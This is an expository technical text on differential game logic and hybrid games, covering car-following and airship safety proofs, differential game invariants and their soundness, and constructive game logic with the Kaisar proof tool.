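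(p − e)² ≤ 1 ∧ v = f → ⟨((u := 1 ∩ u := −1); (g := 1 ∪ g := −1); t := 0; {p′ = v, v′ = u, e′ = f, f′ = g, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1}ᵈ)×⟩ (p − e)² ≤ 1

In each round WALL·E picks his acceleration, EVE picks hers, and WALL·E decides how long both robots move, up to one time unit. He also decides when the game ends.

EVE wins by always setting g to the value of u. The two start with equal speeds, so their speeds stay equal and the distance between them never changes. The assumption to the left of the arrow is also the invariant.

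If EVE must choose first, she can't copy WALL·E's choice, and he can escape from every starting position that the formula allows. In the first round he picks the opposite of her acceleration. After one time unit he has moved 1 unit relative to her and has a relative speed of 2. In the second round he accelerates in the direction he is already moving relative to her. Whatever EVE picks, he moves at least 2 more units relative to her, so he has moved at least 3 in total. They started at most 1 apart, so they are now at least 2 apart.

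In practice, a third party such as the weather may determine the timing, and each robot then has to assume that the timing will favour its opponent. The formula above is EVE's version, because WALL·E controls the timing in it. For WALL·E's version, Platzer changes the diamond to a box and the goal to (p − e)² > 1, and removes the ᵈ from the differential equation so that EVE controls the timing.

If EVE's formula is true in a state, she wins from there even if the third party works against her, and the same goes for WALL·E's. If neither is true, the outcome is a draw, meaning the third party can decide who wins by helping one of them.

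Suppose both robots are at the same place and WALL·E is 5 units faster. If he controls how long each round lasts, he can accelerate away and be at least 5 units from EVE after one time unit. If EVE controls it, she can make every round last zero time, so he never moves. The first result follows from the robots' motion, but the second depends on EVE's ability to stop time, which no real robot has.

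### Claims that are true for the wrong reason

Letting a player stop time is one of several modelling errors that can give that player an undeserved win. These errors are most dangerous when they favour the controller, because the proof then succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the model.

Angel should not decide when a safety game ends. In one version of the cart game, Demon and Angel each push the cart with strength 1, and Angel wants to finish at x ≥ 0. If x ≥ 0 already holds, she wins by ending the loop before the first round. Platzer's *Hybrid Systems & Games* labels this version "boring by skip". If the cart instead starts at rest at x = −1, Angel cannot win, because Demon can always push left and she can at most cancel his push. With strength 2, she can win from any starting state. If Angel controlled the loop in the car game, she could win with the follower one metre behind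 the lead car and driving 20 m/s faster, by ending the game before they collide.

A Demonic loop does not help if Angel chooses how long each round lasts. She can then choose zero time for every round, so the cars never move, however many rounds Demon demands.

Angel can sometimes prevent time from passing even when Demon chooses how long the system evolves. Suppose the evolution domain includes v ≥ 0, as it usually does in models of cars. If Angel brakes at v = 0, the speed would become negative immediately, so the only legal duration is zero and no other vehicle in the model can move either. The remedy is a separate option that sets the acceleration to 0 when the car stands still.

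Demon can also lose by having no legal move, which happens if he faces a test he cannot pass or if the evolution domain is false when the motion starts. A related mistake is to add y > x to the domain, perhaps because the equations describe the cars only until they touch. Demon must keep the motion inside the domain, so he can never cause a collision, and the follower wins however badly it drives. If the starting conditions contradict each other, the formula is true because it covers no states.

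dGL can express checks for some of these mistakes. If α is one round of the game, ⟨α⟩ false is true wherever Angel can leave Demon without a legal move, and ⟨α⟩ t = 0 is true wherever she can prevent time from passing. Both should be false in every state that the claim covers. Neither check finds a goal hidden in the evolution domain. For that, the modeller can try a state in which a crash is unavoidable and see whether the claim is false there.

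Giving Angel control of the loop and the clock can be correct for other kinds of goals. In Platzer's robot football example, Demon kicks the ball towards one of two corners and Angel's goalkeeper runs along the goal line. Angel wins if the goalkeeper is within 1 unit of the ball at a moment Angel chooses. Stopping the clock doesn't bring the ball closer, so the goalkeeper still has to run. Suppose the ball starts 10 m from the line, approaches it at 20 m/s and drifts sideways at 6 m/s, and the goalkeeper starts level with it and runs at 4 m/s. When the ball crosses the line after half a second, the goalkeeper is 1 m away, which is just close enough to win.

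### The car-following game

In the car game, the follower's front is at x and its speed is v. It can speed up at rate A or brake at rate b. The lead car's rear is at y and its speed is w. Its acceleration c can have any value from −B upwards. The constants A, b, B and T are positive, and B ≥ b, so the lead car can brake at least as hard as the follower.

One round, α, consists of these steps in sequence:

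| Step | Game | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | (?E; a := A) ∪ (?v > 0; a := −b) ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) | Angel |
| Lead car | (c := ∗; ?c ≥ −B)ᵈ | Demon |
| Clock | t := 0 | Nobody |
| Motion | {x′ = v, v′ = a, y′ = w, w′ = c, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ w ≥ 0}ᵈ | Demon, who picks the duration |

The claim is J → ⟨α×⟩ y > x. The follower chooses its acceleration a before the lead car acts. It may brake only if v > 0 and must hold a = 0 if v = 0, which keeps the clock from freezing.

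The conditions J and E compare the places where the cars would stop if both braked as hard as they can. A car with speed v that brakes at rate b travels another v²/(2b), so the follower's stopping point is x + v²/(2b) and the lead car's is y + w²/(2B). The invariant J requires the follower to be behind the lead car now and to have the nearer stopping point:

v ≥ 0 ∧ w ≥ 0 ∧ y > x ∧ y + w²/(2B) > x + v²/(2b)

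The condition E for speeding up requires the follower's stopping point to be the nearer one even after it has accelerated for a full cycle:

y + w²/(2B) > x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

J implies y > x, so by the loop rule it is enough to show that Angel can restore J in every round. She always has a legal move because v is positive or zero. Demon can stop the motion at any moment, so J must hold throughout the round.

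1. The lead car's stopping point never moves back. It changes at the rate w + wc/B = w(1 + c/B), which is never negative because c ≥ −B and w ≥ 0.
2. If the follower brakes, its stopping point changes at the rate v − vb/b = 0. If it is standing still, its stopping point is its position, which doesn't change either. In both cases, the follower's stopping point stays nearer than the lead car's.
3. If the follower speeds up for a time t, its stopping point becomes x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2b). This grows with t, and t is at most T, so it never exceeds the right-hand side of E. By E, that is still short of where the lead car's stopping point was at the start of the round.
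4. The cars cannot touch. If they did, consider the first moment of contact, when y = x. The gap was positive until then, so it cannot be growing, which means that v ≥ w. Since B ≥ b, it follows that w²/(2B) ≤ v²/(2b). The lead car's stopping point would then be no further away than the follower's, which contradicts steps 1 to 3.
5. The evolution domain keeps both speeds from going below zero.

Each of Angel's legal moves therefore restores J, so Angel wins with any rule for choosing among them. The calculus's axioms turn Demon's choices of c and t into "for all" statements. Accelerations are constant within a round, so the motion has polynomial solutions and only real arithmetic remains.

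Only step 4 of the proof uses B ≥ b, and the claim is false without that condition. Suppose the follower is travelling at 14 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², the lead car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at only 4 m/s², and the gap is 1 m. The follower's stopping point is 1.25 m short of the lead car's, but if both brake, the cars collide after 0.3 seconds, while the follower is still faster.

A round ends early when a car stops, because the motion may not continue past v = 0 or w = 0. If the lead car stops 0.2 seconds into a 0.5-second cycle, the follower can choose again, although a real controller would have to wait for its next cycle. The proof doesn't depend on this extra decision, because E already allows for a follower that accelerates for the whole cycle, and a stationary lead car is at its stopping point.

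### The two gaps

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and speeds up at 2 m/s², the lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s², and the cycle lasts 0.5 seconds. The follower needs 33.3 m to stop and the lead car 25 m. J therefore holds if the gap is more than 8.3 m, and the follower can then stay safe by braking.

The follower needs a much larger gap to speed up. During the cycle it would cover 10.25 m and reach 21 m/s, from which it needs 36.75 m to stop. The gap must therefore exceed 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22.0 m. At any gap between 8.3 and 22.0 m, the follower must brake under the rules. If the game also let the follower hold its speed at 20 m/s, condition E with A = 0 would apply, which gives a gap of 18.3 m. With a one-second cycle, speeding up would require a gap of 36.3 m.

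The smaller gap is exact. If the lead car's stopping point is no further away than the follower's, Demon brakes as hard as he can until the lead car stops, then keeps it there. The follower can't speed up, because E is false, and its own braking takes it level with the lead car's rear or beyond. With a gap of 8 m, it hits the stationary car at 2 m/s, and with a gap of 9 m, it stops 0.7 m short. Demon's plan doesn't depend on what the follower does, so choosing second would not let the follower win from any more states.

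A follower that always brakes also wins this game from every state in which J holds, so the safety claim alone doesn't show that the car can get anywhere. E identifies states in which the follower can safely do something more useful than brake.

### A robot in a factory

Quesel and Platzer proved a larger game of this kind in *Playing Hybrid Games with KeYmaera* (2012). They used a separate game logic that they had added to the older prover KeYmaera, and Platzer notes that the case study translates to dGL. A robot moves on a rectangular factory floor with two conveyor belts. In each round, the factory may switch on the belt under the robot, which instantly adds to the robot's speed. The robot then chooses its acceleration in both directions, and the factory decides how long the round lasts, up to ε.

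The robot has to stay within the walls and leave an area near its starting point within time ε, because other machines may enter after that without watching out for it. Always accelerating fails, and so does always braking. The robot can't plan to accelerate for exactly ε either, since the factory decides when the robot next gets to choose.

In this logic, the factory announces the number of rounds before play begins, while Demon in dGL decides after each round whether to play another. Knowing the number helps the robot little, because the factory can announce a large one and, once the robot has hit a wall, let the remaining rounds last zero time.

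The invariant plays the same role as J. It requires the robot to have enough room to brake before the far wall even if a belt that has not yet acted on it switches on. For the area that the robot must leave, the invariant also tracks how far the robot has come and how much time it has used. The robot's brake sets the acceleration to 0 at standstill, for the same reason as in the car game.

| Result | Proof steps | Steps done by hand |
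|---|---|---|
| The robot can stay within the walls | 2,471 | 159 |
| Along one axis, it can also leave the area in time | 375,079 | 1,673 |

Quesel and Platzer supplied the invariants and simplified the arithmetic by hand. KeYmaera checked the two results separately, and Quesel and Platzer combine them with a short remark that every strategy for the second result is compatible with some strategy for the first. This argument is necessary because, in a game, a player who can reach either of two goals may be unable to reach both.

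## Games in which both players steer at once, 2015 to 2017

A turn-based game keeps each gust constant until the round ends, so it can underestimate the danger to the controller. Suppose a load hangs at rest on a cable below a hovering helicopter, and a steady side wind would eventually hold it 1 m off centre. When the wind starts, the load swings out to 2 m. If the wind reverses at that moment, the load swings back to 4 m on the other side. Within a long round, the game leaves out this larger swing because the wind cannot reverse between two of the pilot's decisions. The game can also overestimate the danger, because a pilot who watches the load could correct in the middle of a round.

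Platzer's *Differential Hybrid Games*, from 2015 and in its journal version from 2017, adds one move to dGL:

x′ = f(x, y, z) &ᵈ y ∈ Y & z ∈ Z

At every instant, Demon chooses y from the set Y and Angel chooses z from the set Z. The raised d shows that Demon chooses y. A differential hybrid game can combine this move with all the others, so a loop can contain both continuous steering and discrete choices. Because Angel decides when the motion stops, safety claims are easiest to write with Demon as the controller and Angel as the environment. This section uses those roles except where Angel has a goal to reach.

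### What each player knows

When players alternate, the program text shows who moves first, but when both steer at once, the rules must still specify who can react to whom. This can determine who wins. For example, in x′ = (y − z)², with both inputs in [−1, 1], one player chooses y to make x grow as little as possible, and the other chooses z to make it grow.

If the player who controls y can see z at every instant, he can keep x constant by copying z. If the player who controls z can see y instead, she picks −1 whenever y is at least 0 and 1 otherwise. The inputs then always differ by at least 1, so x grows at a rate of at least 1. Her opponent can do no better than keep y at 0, which holds the rate to exactly 1. After ten seconds, x is either unchanged or 10 units larger, depending only on which player sees the other's input.

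A rule that picks an input from the current state can fail to describe any motion, even though it seems the obvious way to define a strategy. Suppose a player pushes a point right at speed 1 when x ≤ 0 and left when x > 0. At x = 0 the point must move right, but as soon as it has moved at all it must move left, so no path from x = 0 obeys the rule.

The theory of differential games uses non-anticipative strategies. Such a strategy takes the opponent's whole input signal and returns the player's own, but its output at time s may depend only on the opponent's input up to and including time s. Each pair of signals produces exactly one path. The player with the strategy has a slight advantage because they see the opponent's present input.

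This leads to two numbers for a game with a payoff at the end. The lower value is the payoff when the minimising player has that advantage, and the upper value is the payoff when the maximising player has it. In the example, if x starts at 0 and the payoff is x after T seconds, the lower value is 0 and the upper value is T. The two values agree if Isaacs's condition holds, which requires that, for every state x and every vector p,

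min over y of max over z of p · f(x, y, z) = max over z of min over y of p · f(x, y, z).

With p = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0 in the example. The condition holds whenever f is the sum of a part that depends on y and a part that depends on z. That is why the order didn't matter for r′ = u + d, which describes the vehicle steering away from an obstacle in the section on pursuit games.

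dGL always gives the advantage to Angel, under the diamond and the box alike. Both brackets therefore describe the same game, and Platzer shows that determinacy still holds.

Angel must name a finite time limit in advance, but she may watch the motion and stop earlier. Suppose Demon drives a car from x = −9 at any speed between 1 and 2, and the car must be in the target, strictly between −1 and 1, if Angel stops the game at a time strictly between 4 and 8. If Angel had to announce the exact stopping time, Demon could pick a speed that put the car in the target at that time. Instead, she checks the car at time 4.1. If it is outside the target, she stops. If it is inside, she waits until time 7, by which point the car has moved at least 2.9 units further and left the target.

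### Differential game invariants

Solving such a game directly would mean reasoning about every measurable signal and every strategy that responds to it. The rule for differential game invariants replaces this with a check at each state:

A proof of ∃y ∈ Y ∀z ∈ Z F′ establishes F → [x′ = f(x, y, z) &ᵈ y ∈ Y & z ∈ Z] F.

F′ is the derivative of the condition F, with f(x, y, z) in place of x′. If F is g ≥ 0 or g > 0, F′ requires that g does not decrease. If F has several parts, this requirement applies to each of them. The premise must hold at every state x. Its quantifiers reflect that Angel sees Demon's input before choosing, so Demon needs an input that works against every response Angel could make.

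For the vehicle, u is in [−1, 1], d is in [−D, D], and the invariant is r ≥ 1. Its derivative is r′ ≥ 0, so the premise is

∃u ∈ [−1, 1] ∀d ∈ [−D, D] u + d ≥ 0.

The input u = 1 works exactly when D ≤ 1, so one line of arithmetic covers every such D for unlimited time. To prove x ≤ 0 in the game x′ = (y − z)², the same rule requires a single y with (y − z)² ≤ 0 for all z, and no such y exists. If the quantifiers were reversed, y could be chosen equal to z, and the rule would prove that Demon can keep x from growing even though he moves before Angel.

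The rule also shows that the evader can avoid capture in a simple pursuit game. An evader at m with top speed M flees a pursuer at l with top speed L ≤ M, and both can turn instantly. The invariant is |l − m|² > 0, which means the two are never at the same point. If the evader moves directly away from the pursuer at top speed, it increases the squared distance at least as fast as the pursuer can reduce it, so the rule's premise holds.

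The way F is written can matter as much as the region it describes. Suppose x′ = u + d with D = 0.5, and the controller must stay in the corridor 0 < x < 10. If F is written as two inequalities, the derivative condition requires that x neither decrease nor increase, and no u can guarantee that against the disturbance. Writing F as x(10 − x) > 0 describes the same region but changes the condition to (10 − 2x)(u + d) ≥ 0, which the controller satisfies by steering towards the middle.

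A companion rule, differential game refinement, transfers Demon's win from one game to another if he can imitate in the new game every move he had in the old one and Angel gains no new moves.

### Why the rule is hard to justify

The premise supplies a good input at every state, but not an input signal over time. Joining up the local choices may produce a rule like the one above that no path obeys. Platzer's soundness proof therefore never builds the signal directly. It uses the HJI equation, as follows:

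1. Turn F into a function g that is positive where F holds, with a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or".
2. By the premise, Demon can always keep g from falling. This makes g, unchanged over time, a viscosity subsolution of the equation for the lower value V.
3. A comparison theorem shows that a subsolution that matches V at the final time cannot exceed it earlier, so g ≤ V.
4. If g is positive at the start, V is positive for every time limit. By the definition of V, Demon then has a winning signal against each of Angel's strategies.

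Minimums create kinks, where g has no gradient. At a kink, the proof uses the superdifferential, the set of slopes of all planes that touch the graph of g from above. For min(x, 10 − x) at x = 5, these are all the slopes from −1 to 1. To be a subsolution, g must pass the test for each of these slopes. It does, because the rule requires one y that works for all parts of F, and a y that works for two gradients also works for any weighted average of them. The matching test for supersolutions uses the subdifferential, the set of slopes of all planes that touch the graph from below.

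To cover early stopping, the proof borrows the frozen motion of Mitchell and colleagues.

The argument is sound for strict conditions such as g > 0. For g ≥ 0, Demon may start at a state where V is exactly zero, which ensures only that he can get arbitrarily close to success. Platzer argues that Demon can also succeed exactly if the input sets are closed and bounded and the time is finite. Platzer offers this as a repair for a circular step in the 2005 proof by Mitchell and colleagues, who confirmed the error.

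That claim is too general. Suppose x′ = y, where Demon chooses y to be 1 or −1, and F is x² ≤ 0, which holds only at 0. The derivative of x² is 2xy, and at every x at least one of the two inputs makes it at most 0. The rule would therefore imply that Demon can hold the point at 0, but the point always moves at speed 1. Demon can still keep it as near to 0 as he likes by switching quickly, so the value of the game is zero.

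Allowing every y between −1 and 1 fixes this example but not a similar one, x′ = y + z with both inputs in [−1, 1]. In that game Angel sees y and pushes in the same direction, so the point always moves at speed 1 or more. Hirsch and colleagues' 2026 counterexample to the 2005 theorem also concerns states of value zero.

Proofs about strict conditions avoid the difficulty. Proofs in which one constant input works throughout also avoid it, because integrating the inequality then gives the result without any theory of values. In the vehicle example, u = 1 is such an input.

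### Differential game variants

A differential game variant shows that Angel can reach a condition, whereas an invariant shows that Demon can preserve one. To prove that Angel can bring about g ≥ 0, it is enough to find a fixed ε > 0 such that, at every state where g ≤ 0, some z makes g increase at a rate of at least ε whatever y is. The same ε must work at all these states because, if the rate could shrink near the goal, the state might approach the goal forever without reaching it, as x approaches 0 under x′ = −x.

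In Platzer's spiral game, a point (x, u) moves in the plane, Demon spins it around the origin, and Angel can push it inwards or outwards:

x′ = zx − yu, u′ = zu + yx, with y in [−2, 2] and z in [−1, 1].

Angel wants to reach the disc x² + u² ≤ 1, so g is 1 − x² − u². The terms with y cancel in the derivative of g, which leaves −2z(x² + u²). With z = −1, this is at least 2 outside the disc, so ε = 2 works. From a distance of 3 from the centre, g starts at −8 and the rule bounds the time by 4. The actual time is about 1.1, because the point moves inward faster when it is further out.

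The variant rule makes Angel pick z before she knows y. The game doesn't require this, so the rule can fail on a game that she wins.

### An airship in changing wind

An airship flies at a fixed height near an obstacle, such as a mountain. The model has two kinds of weather. Local turbulence changes from moment to moment. The wind field changes only now and then, and so does the obstacle that currently matters. Let x be the airship's position, o the obstacle's centre and c its radius. The wind has velocity v, the propeller can add a velocity of up to p in any direction, and turbulence can add up to r. The claim is:

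c > 0 ∧ |x − o| ≥ c → [(v := ∗; o := ∗; c := ∗; ?C; {x′ = v + py + rz &ᵈ |y| ≤ 1 & |z| ≤ 1})∗] |x − o| ≥ c

Demon is the pilot and picks y. Angel is the weather and picks the turbulence z after Demon picks y. She also sets the wind, the obstacle, the length of each phase and the number of phases. The main work of the proof is finding C, a condition that gives the pilot enough warning. Angel must pass the test C each time she changes the wind or the obstacle.

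| Propeller | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|
| p < r | Nothing reliable, since turbulence can overpower the propeller |
| r < p ≤ \|v\| + r | Avoid the obstacle if C holds |
| p ≥ \|v\| + r | Stay safe from any position outside the obstacle by steering directly away from it |

In the middle case, the pilot cannot hold position against the wind and has to move sideways to avoid being blown into the obstacle. Against the worst turbulence, moving sideways by the obstacle's radius may take c/(p − r) seconds, during which the wind carries the airship c|v|/(p − r) towards the obstacle. Let q be the point at that distance directly upwind of the obstacle's centre. C requires the airship and the obstacle to be on opposite sides of at least one of the two tangents from q to the obstacle.

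If n is the direction perpendicular to such a tangent, pointing away from the obstacle, this means n · (x − o) ≥ c. The pilot flies in direction n at full power. The wind pushes the airship back toward the tangent at exactly p − r, the propeller contributes p, and turbulence takes away at most r. The airship's velocity in direction n is therefore at least −(p − r) + p − r = 0, so it never crosses the tangent. Since n works for the whole phase, the pilot doesn't have to react to the turbulence.

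Platzer's illustration uses p = 3/4 and r = 1/2. With these values, a wind of speed 1 and an obstacle of radius 1, q is 4 units upwind of the obstacle's centre. An airship 5 units directly upwind is safe if the pilot turns almost straight across the wind, about 14.5 degrees into it. At 3 units, turbulence can force a collision by always blowing against the propeller. This leaves the pilot a speed of at most 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 to add to the wind, too slow to clear the obstacle sideways before the wind carries the airship into it. If the wind speed is 2, q is 8 units upwind.

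The border is therefore exact only on the upwind side. An airship directly downwind of the obstacle violates C even though the pilot could let the wind carry it away.

C, together with the assumptions on the speeds, also serves as the loop invariant. When a new wind or obstacle appears, the test ensures that the airship is on the safe side of a new tangent, and the pilot picks a new heading. The proof doesn't apply to a mountain that comes out of the fog 3 units ahead. It also assumes that only one obstacle matters at a time and that the propeller changes the airship's velocity instantly, without inertia.

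### What the rules leave to the user

If the premise fails for some F, the controller may still win with another invariant, as in the corridor, or may have no winning strategy. The rules do not distinguish these cases. The user has to supply F, and finding it took most of the ingenuity in the airship example. Once F is fixed, the premise is a formula of real arithmetic that a decision procedure can check. The time this takes can grow steeply with the number of variables. Platzer expects that methods for generating invariants of ordinary differential equations will extend to games. *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* (2018) pursues a related aim for games in which one player must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, and also treats the lower and upper values as viscosity solutions.

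Letting both players steer continuously makes models more natural but adds no expressive power to dGL, because every formula about a differential hybrid game has an equivalent formula about an ordinary hybrid game. The translation writes the conditions for a viscosity solution into the formula and encodes the whole value function as one real number, so it is of no practical use for proofs. Differential games without discrete moves are strictly less expressive than hybrid games, whereas hybrid systems, which have no opponent, reduce to differential equations alone.

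Tool support lags behind the theory. The KeYmaera project page, *Differential Game Logic for Hybrid Games*, lists an implementation of dGL for hybrid games in KeYmaera X but none for differential games. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of provers, included three small hybrid games. KeYmaera X proved all three from scripts and two without help, and the other provers did not enter that category. A user with a differential game can still give the premise to an arithmetic solver, but the step from the premise to the winning strategy then relies on the published soundness proof, which the prover has not checked.

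## Turning proofs into programs that play, from 2020

A controller needs a rule that a computer can follow, and a proof in dGL that a winning strategy exists does not always contain one. Suppose Demon picks a real number x, and Angel then sets a to 1 or 0:

⟨(x := ∗)ᵈ; (a := 1 ∪ a := 0)⟩ (a = 1 ↔ x = 0)

This is easy to prove. Either x = 0, and Angel wins with a := 1, or x ≠ 0, and she wins with a := 0. But a computer receives a real number as a sequence of better and better approximations. If Demon picks 0, the computer reads 0.0, 0.00, 0.000 and so on, and it can never rule out that a nonzero digit will follow. Angel therefore has a winning strategy that no program can carry out.

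The proof relies on the law of excluded middle, "P or not P", which lets it split into two cases without a method for finding out which one applies. Constructive logic drops this law. A constructive proof of "P or Q" contains a way to establish one of the two, and a constructive proof that some number exists contains a way to compute it. Such a proof is in effect a program. Logicians call this link the Curry–Howard correspondence.

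*Constructive Game Logic* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) works out the correspondence between proofs and programs for Parikh's games with variables that hold rational numbers, which a computer can compare exactly. *Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) adds real numbers and differential equations. The result, constructive differential game logic (CdGL), has essentially the same formulas as dGL, but ⟨α⟩P means that Angel has a winning strategy that a computer can follow, and [α]P means the same for Demon. The opponent's moves need not be computable, since the opponent of a physical controller is rarely a computer.

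### What the program contains

A proof of ⟨α⟩P yields a program for Angel, whose parts depend on who makes each choice in α.

| Operator | Angel's choice: her program contains | Demon's choice: her program contains |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A branch, computed from the current state, and a strategy for it | A strategy for each branch |
| x := ∗ | A value for x | A response to every value |
| ?Q | Evidence that Q is true | A response that may use Demon's evidence for Q |
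| Differential equation | A duration, a solution and evidence that the evolution domain holds throughout | A response to every duration the domain allows |
| Loop | A rule for stopping and a measure that decreases in every round | A strategy for one round that restores the invariant |

The measure guarantees that Angel eventually stops, although she may not know in advance when. Suppose a counter c starts at 10, Demon lowers it by 1 or 2 in each round, and Angel must stop when c is between 0 and 2. Her program stops as soon as c ≤ 2, and the measure is the amount by which c exceeds 2. This takes four to eight rounds, depending on Demon's choices. Angel would lose if she had to announce the number of rounds in advance. If she announced five or fewer, Demon could subtract 1 each time and leave c at 5 or more. If she announced six or more, he could subtract 2 each time and push c below 0.

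A measure that takes real values must fall by some fixed minimum in each round, because otherwise it could decrease forever, as the sequence 1, ½, ¼ does. A measure can also be a pair of numbers, compared by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second. In the earlier game, where Angel tries to bring x between 0 and 1 and Demon may increase x whenever she adds 1, the pair is the number of additions she still needs and x rounded down. An addition lowers the first number however far Demon then raises x, and a subtraction lowers the second. Angel needs no bound on the number of rounds, but to decide when to stop she must compare x with 0 and 1, which is possible if x is rational.

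### EVE's copying strategy as a program

In the game between the two robots, EVE wins by matching her acceleration g to WALL·E's acceleration u. The proof uses the invariant (p − e)² ≤ 1 ∧ v = f, and its steps supply the parts of her program:

1. WALL·E controls the loop, so the proof shows how to restore the invariant in one round. The program repeats that round's strategy.
2. WALL·E chooses u, so the proof covers both u = 1 and u = −1, and the program has a response to each.
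3. EVE chooses g. The proof takes the branch g := 1 in the first case and g := −1 in the second.
4. WALL·E chooses the duration, so the proof covers every time from 0 to 1. EVE has nothing to decide here, and this step contributes only evidence that the invariant still holds.

Without the evidence, the program is:

```
while WALL·E starts another round:
    wait for u
    if u = 1 then g := 1 else g := −1
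    wait until WALL·E ends the motion
```

A rough measurement is enough to check whether u = 1, because u has only two possible values. If both robots could choose any acceleration between −1 and 1, the program could simply set g := u.

For games with rational numbers, Bohrer and Platzer prove that every proof of a diamond or box formula yields a program that plays a winning strategy. For hybrid games, they define a function that plays a program for Angel against one for Demon. It computes a final state in which both players' goals are true, so the players cannot both have winning programs for opposite goals.

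### Determinacy and exact comparisons

Determinacy fails as a general law in constructive logic. In the game ?true, neither player has a decision to make, so "Angel can force not P, or Demon can force P" reduces to "not P, or P". A constructive proof of determinacy would therefore include a method for settling every statement P. Determinacy also fails constructively in the game that opened this section, where every play has a winner, but Demon has no winning strategy and Angel has none that a computer can follow.

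Losing determinacy also changes the calculus. In dGL, the axiom for the dual operator is ⟨αᵈ⟩P ↔ ¬⟨α⟩¬P, whereas CdGL uses ⟨αᵈ⟩P ↔ [α]P directly. The loop invariant rule, which Platzer derived using determinacy, becomes a basic rule. The proof of the dual filibuster still works if it skips line 4, which contains the negations.

Exact comparison of real numbers is not computable either. But for any margin ε > 0, a program can always establish f > g or f < g + ε by computing f and g precisely enough. If both are true, either answer is correct.

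This affects the following car very little. The car may speed up only if the lead car's stopping point is beyond a certain position. With a margin of 10 cm, the program speeds up only after establishing that this is true and otherwise brakes, so it never speeds up wrongly but may brake unnecessarily when the stopping point is less than 10 cm beyond that position.

The same model contains a comparison that adding a margin can't fix. The follower must choose a := −b if v > 0 and a := 0 if v = 0, and no program can always tell these cases apart. One solution is to give this choice to Demon, who may compare numbers exactly. This also describes a real car better, since the driver only presses the brake, and physics determines whether the car slows down or stands still.

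Some claims have a constructive proof only if the goal is weakened. One example, over the real numbers, is Angel's win in the game with the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose x starts at exactly 0 and Demon never raises it. A winning program must eventually stop at 0, after reading finitely many approximations of x. A starting value slightly below 0 could produce the same approximations up to that point, so the program would make the same moves and stop just below 0, where Angel loses. Angel can win if values slightly below 0 also count as a win.

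Bohrer and Platzer prove an exact result for a car that must stop precisely at a position g without ever passing it. The car starts at rest at 0. In each round, Angel picks an acceleration between −B and A, and Demon decides how long the motion lasts, up to T. After the motion, Angel loses if the car is past g. If it isn't, Demon loses if he used no more than T/2. Because the car's position is checked first, the car has to be safe even if Demon stops early. Without the minimum duration, Demon could halve each round's length, which would keep the total time finite and the car short of g.

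Their controller accelerates and brakes at no more than C, the smaller of A and B. At position x, the speed must not exceed

min(√(2Cx), √(2C(g − x))).

The first term is the speed the car reaches by accelerating at C from the start, and the second is the highest speed from which it can still stop at g. If C is 2 m/s² and g is 100 m, the limit peaks at 14.1 m/s at the halfway point. With rounds of up to one second, a car that has accelerated at C all the way must choose a lower acceleration from 36.9 m onwards, or it might pass the halfway point too fast before its next decision.

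The proof can be exact because a program can compute the minimum of two real numbers without deciding which is smaller. It outputs the digits they share and picks one number only when their digits differ. Bohrer and Platzer take the result as a sign that constructive proofs are not too burdensome in practice, although they note that real controllers are only expected to reach a goal to within finite precision.

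### From a game to a system without choices for Angel

Once EVE has a strategy, her moves can go into the game as fixed instructions. If M stands for the motion, the result is:

(p − e)² ≤ 1 ∧ v = f → [((u := 1; g := 1; t := 0; M) ∪ (u := −1; g := −1; t := 0; M))∗] (p − e)² ≤ 1

Every remaining choice belongs to WALL·E, so this is an ordinary dL formula about a hybrid system, and the box means "after all runs". Researchers had long assumed that this substitution always works. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, defined it for constructive proofs and proved three theorems about the result:

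- It is a system, meaning that it contains no dual operator.
- The goal that the strategy achieves in the game is true after all runs of the system.
- Any goal that is true after all runs of the system is one that the controller can force in the game.

The last theorem states that the system refines the game. All three theorems are needed to rule out useless translations. The program ?false has no successful runs, so every goal is vacuously true after all its runs, and it would satisfy the first two theorems. The unchanged game would satisfy the last two.

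In games, a controller that can force each of two goals, P and Q, cannot always force both at once, as the corridor game shows. Together, the theorems show that it can force both with the same strategy if the proof of P yields a system in which Q is also true after all runs. Quesel and Platzer had used an informal remark about compatible strategies to combine their two results about the factory robot, and this result gives a formal way to make such an argument.

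The translation is consistent with the result that dGL expresses more than dL. It needs a proof as well as a formula, so someone must have found a winning strategy first. It also requires that the tests and assumptions in the proof contain no games of their own. Bohrer and Platzer know of no practical example that violates this restriction.

Different proofs of the same claim can produce different systems. A proof that solves the differential equation produces a system that keeps the equation, while a proof that uses an invariant produces one that allows any motion respecting the invariant. The second kind is useful for monitoring, because real vehicles never follow an equation exactly but often stay within an invariant. Inequalities are better for monitoring than equations. A monitor that checked v = f for EVE would raise constant alarms, since two real robots never have exactly equal speeds.

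### Kaisar and generated code

The 2020 papers described the extraction method but did not implement it. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) presented Kaisar, the first tool for CdGL proofs. An earlier version of Kaisar, from *Toward Structured Proofs for Dynamic Logics* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2019), ran inside KeYmaera X and handled only dL. Bohrer and Platzer used it to prove the safety of a parachute and a ground robot.

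A Kaisar user writes the controller's strategy as a program, adds invariants and other claims next to the lines they concern, and proves by hand whatever the tool can't prove automatically. Kaisar then uses refinement to check that the program is a legal way to play the given game. The user can also label points in the program and refer to the state at those points, for example to compare a car's current position with its predicted position at the end of the cycle.

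Bohrer and Platzer tested Kaisar by reproducing and extending case studies of driving in one and two dimensions, in which an adversary could disturb the controller's timing and the vehicle's motion within set limits. They compared the proofs with versions in Bellerophon, the proof language of KeYmaera X, by counting total lines and the lines that changed when the model changed. They call these counts incomplete proxies for readability and ease of maintenance. The case studies are evidence that Kaisar can check strategies for realistic driving models, but people still had to devise the strategies.

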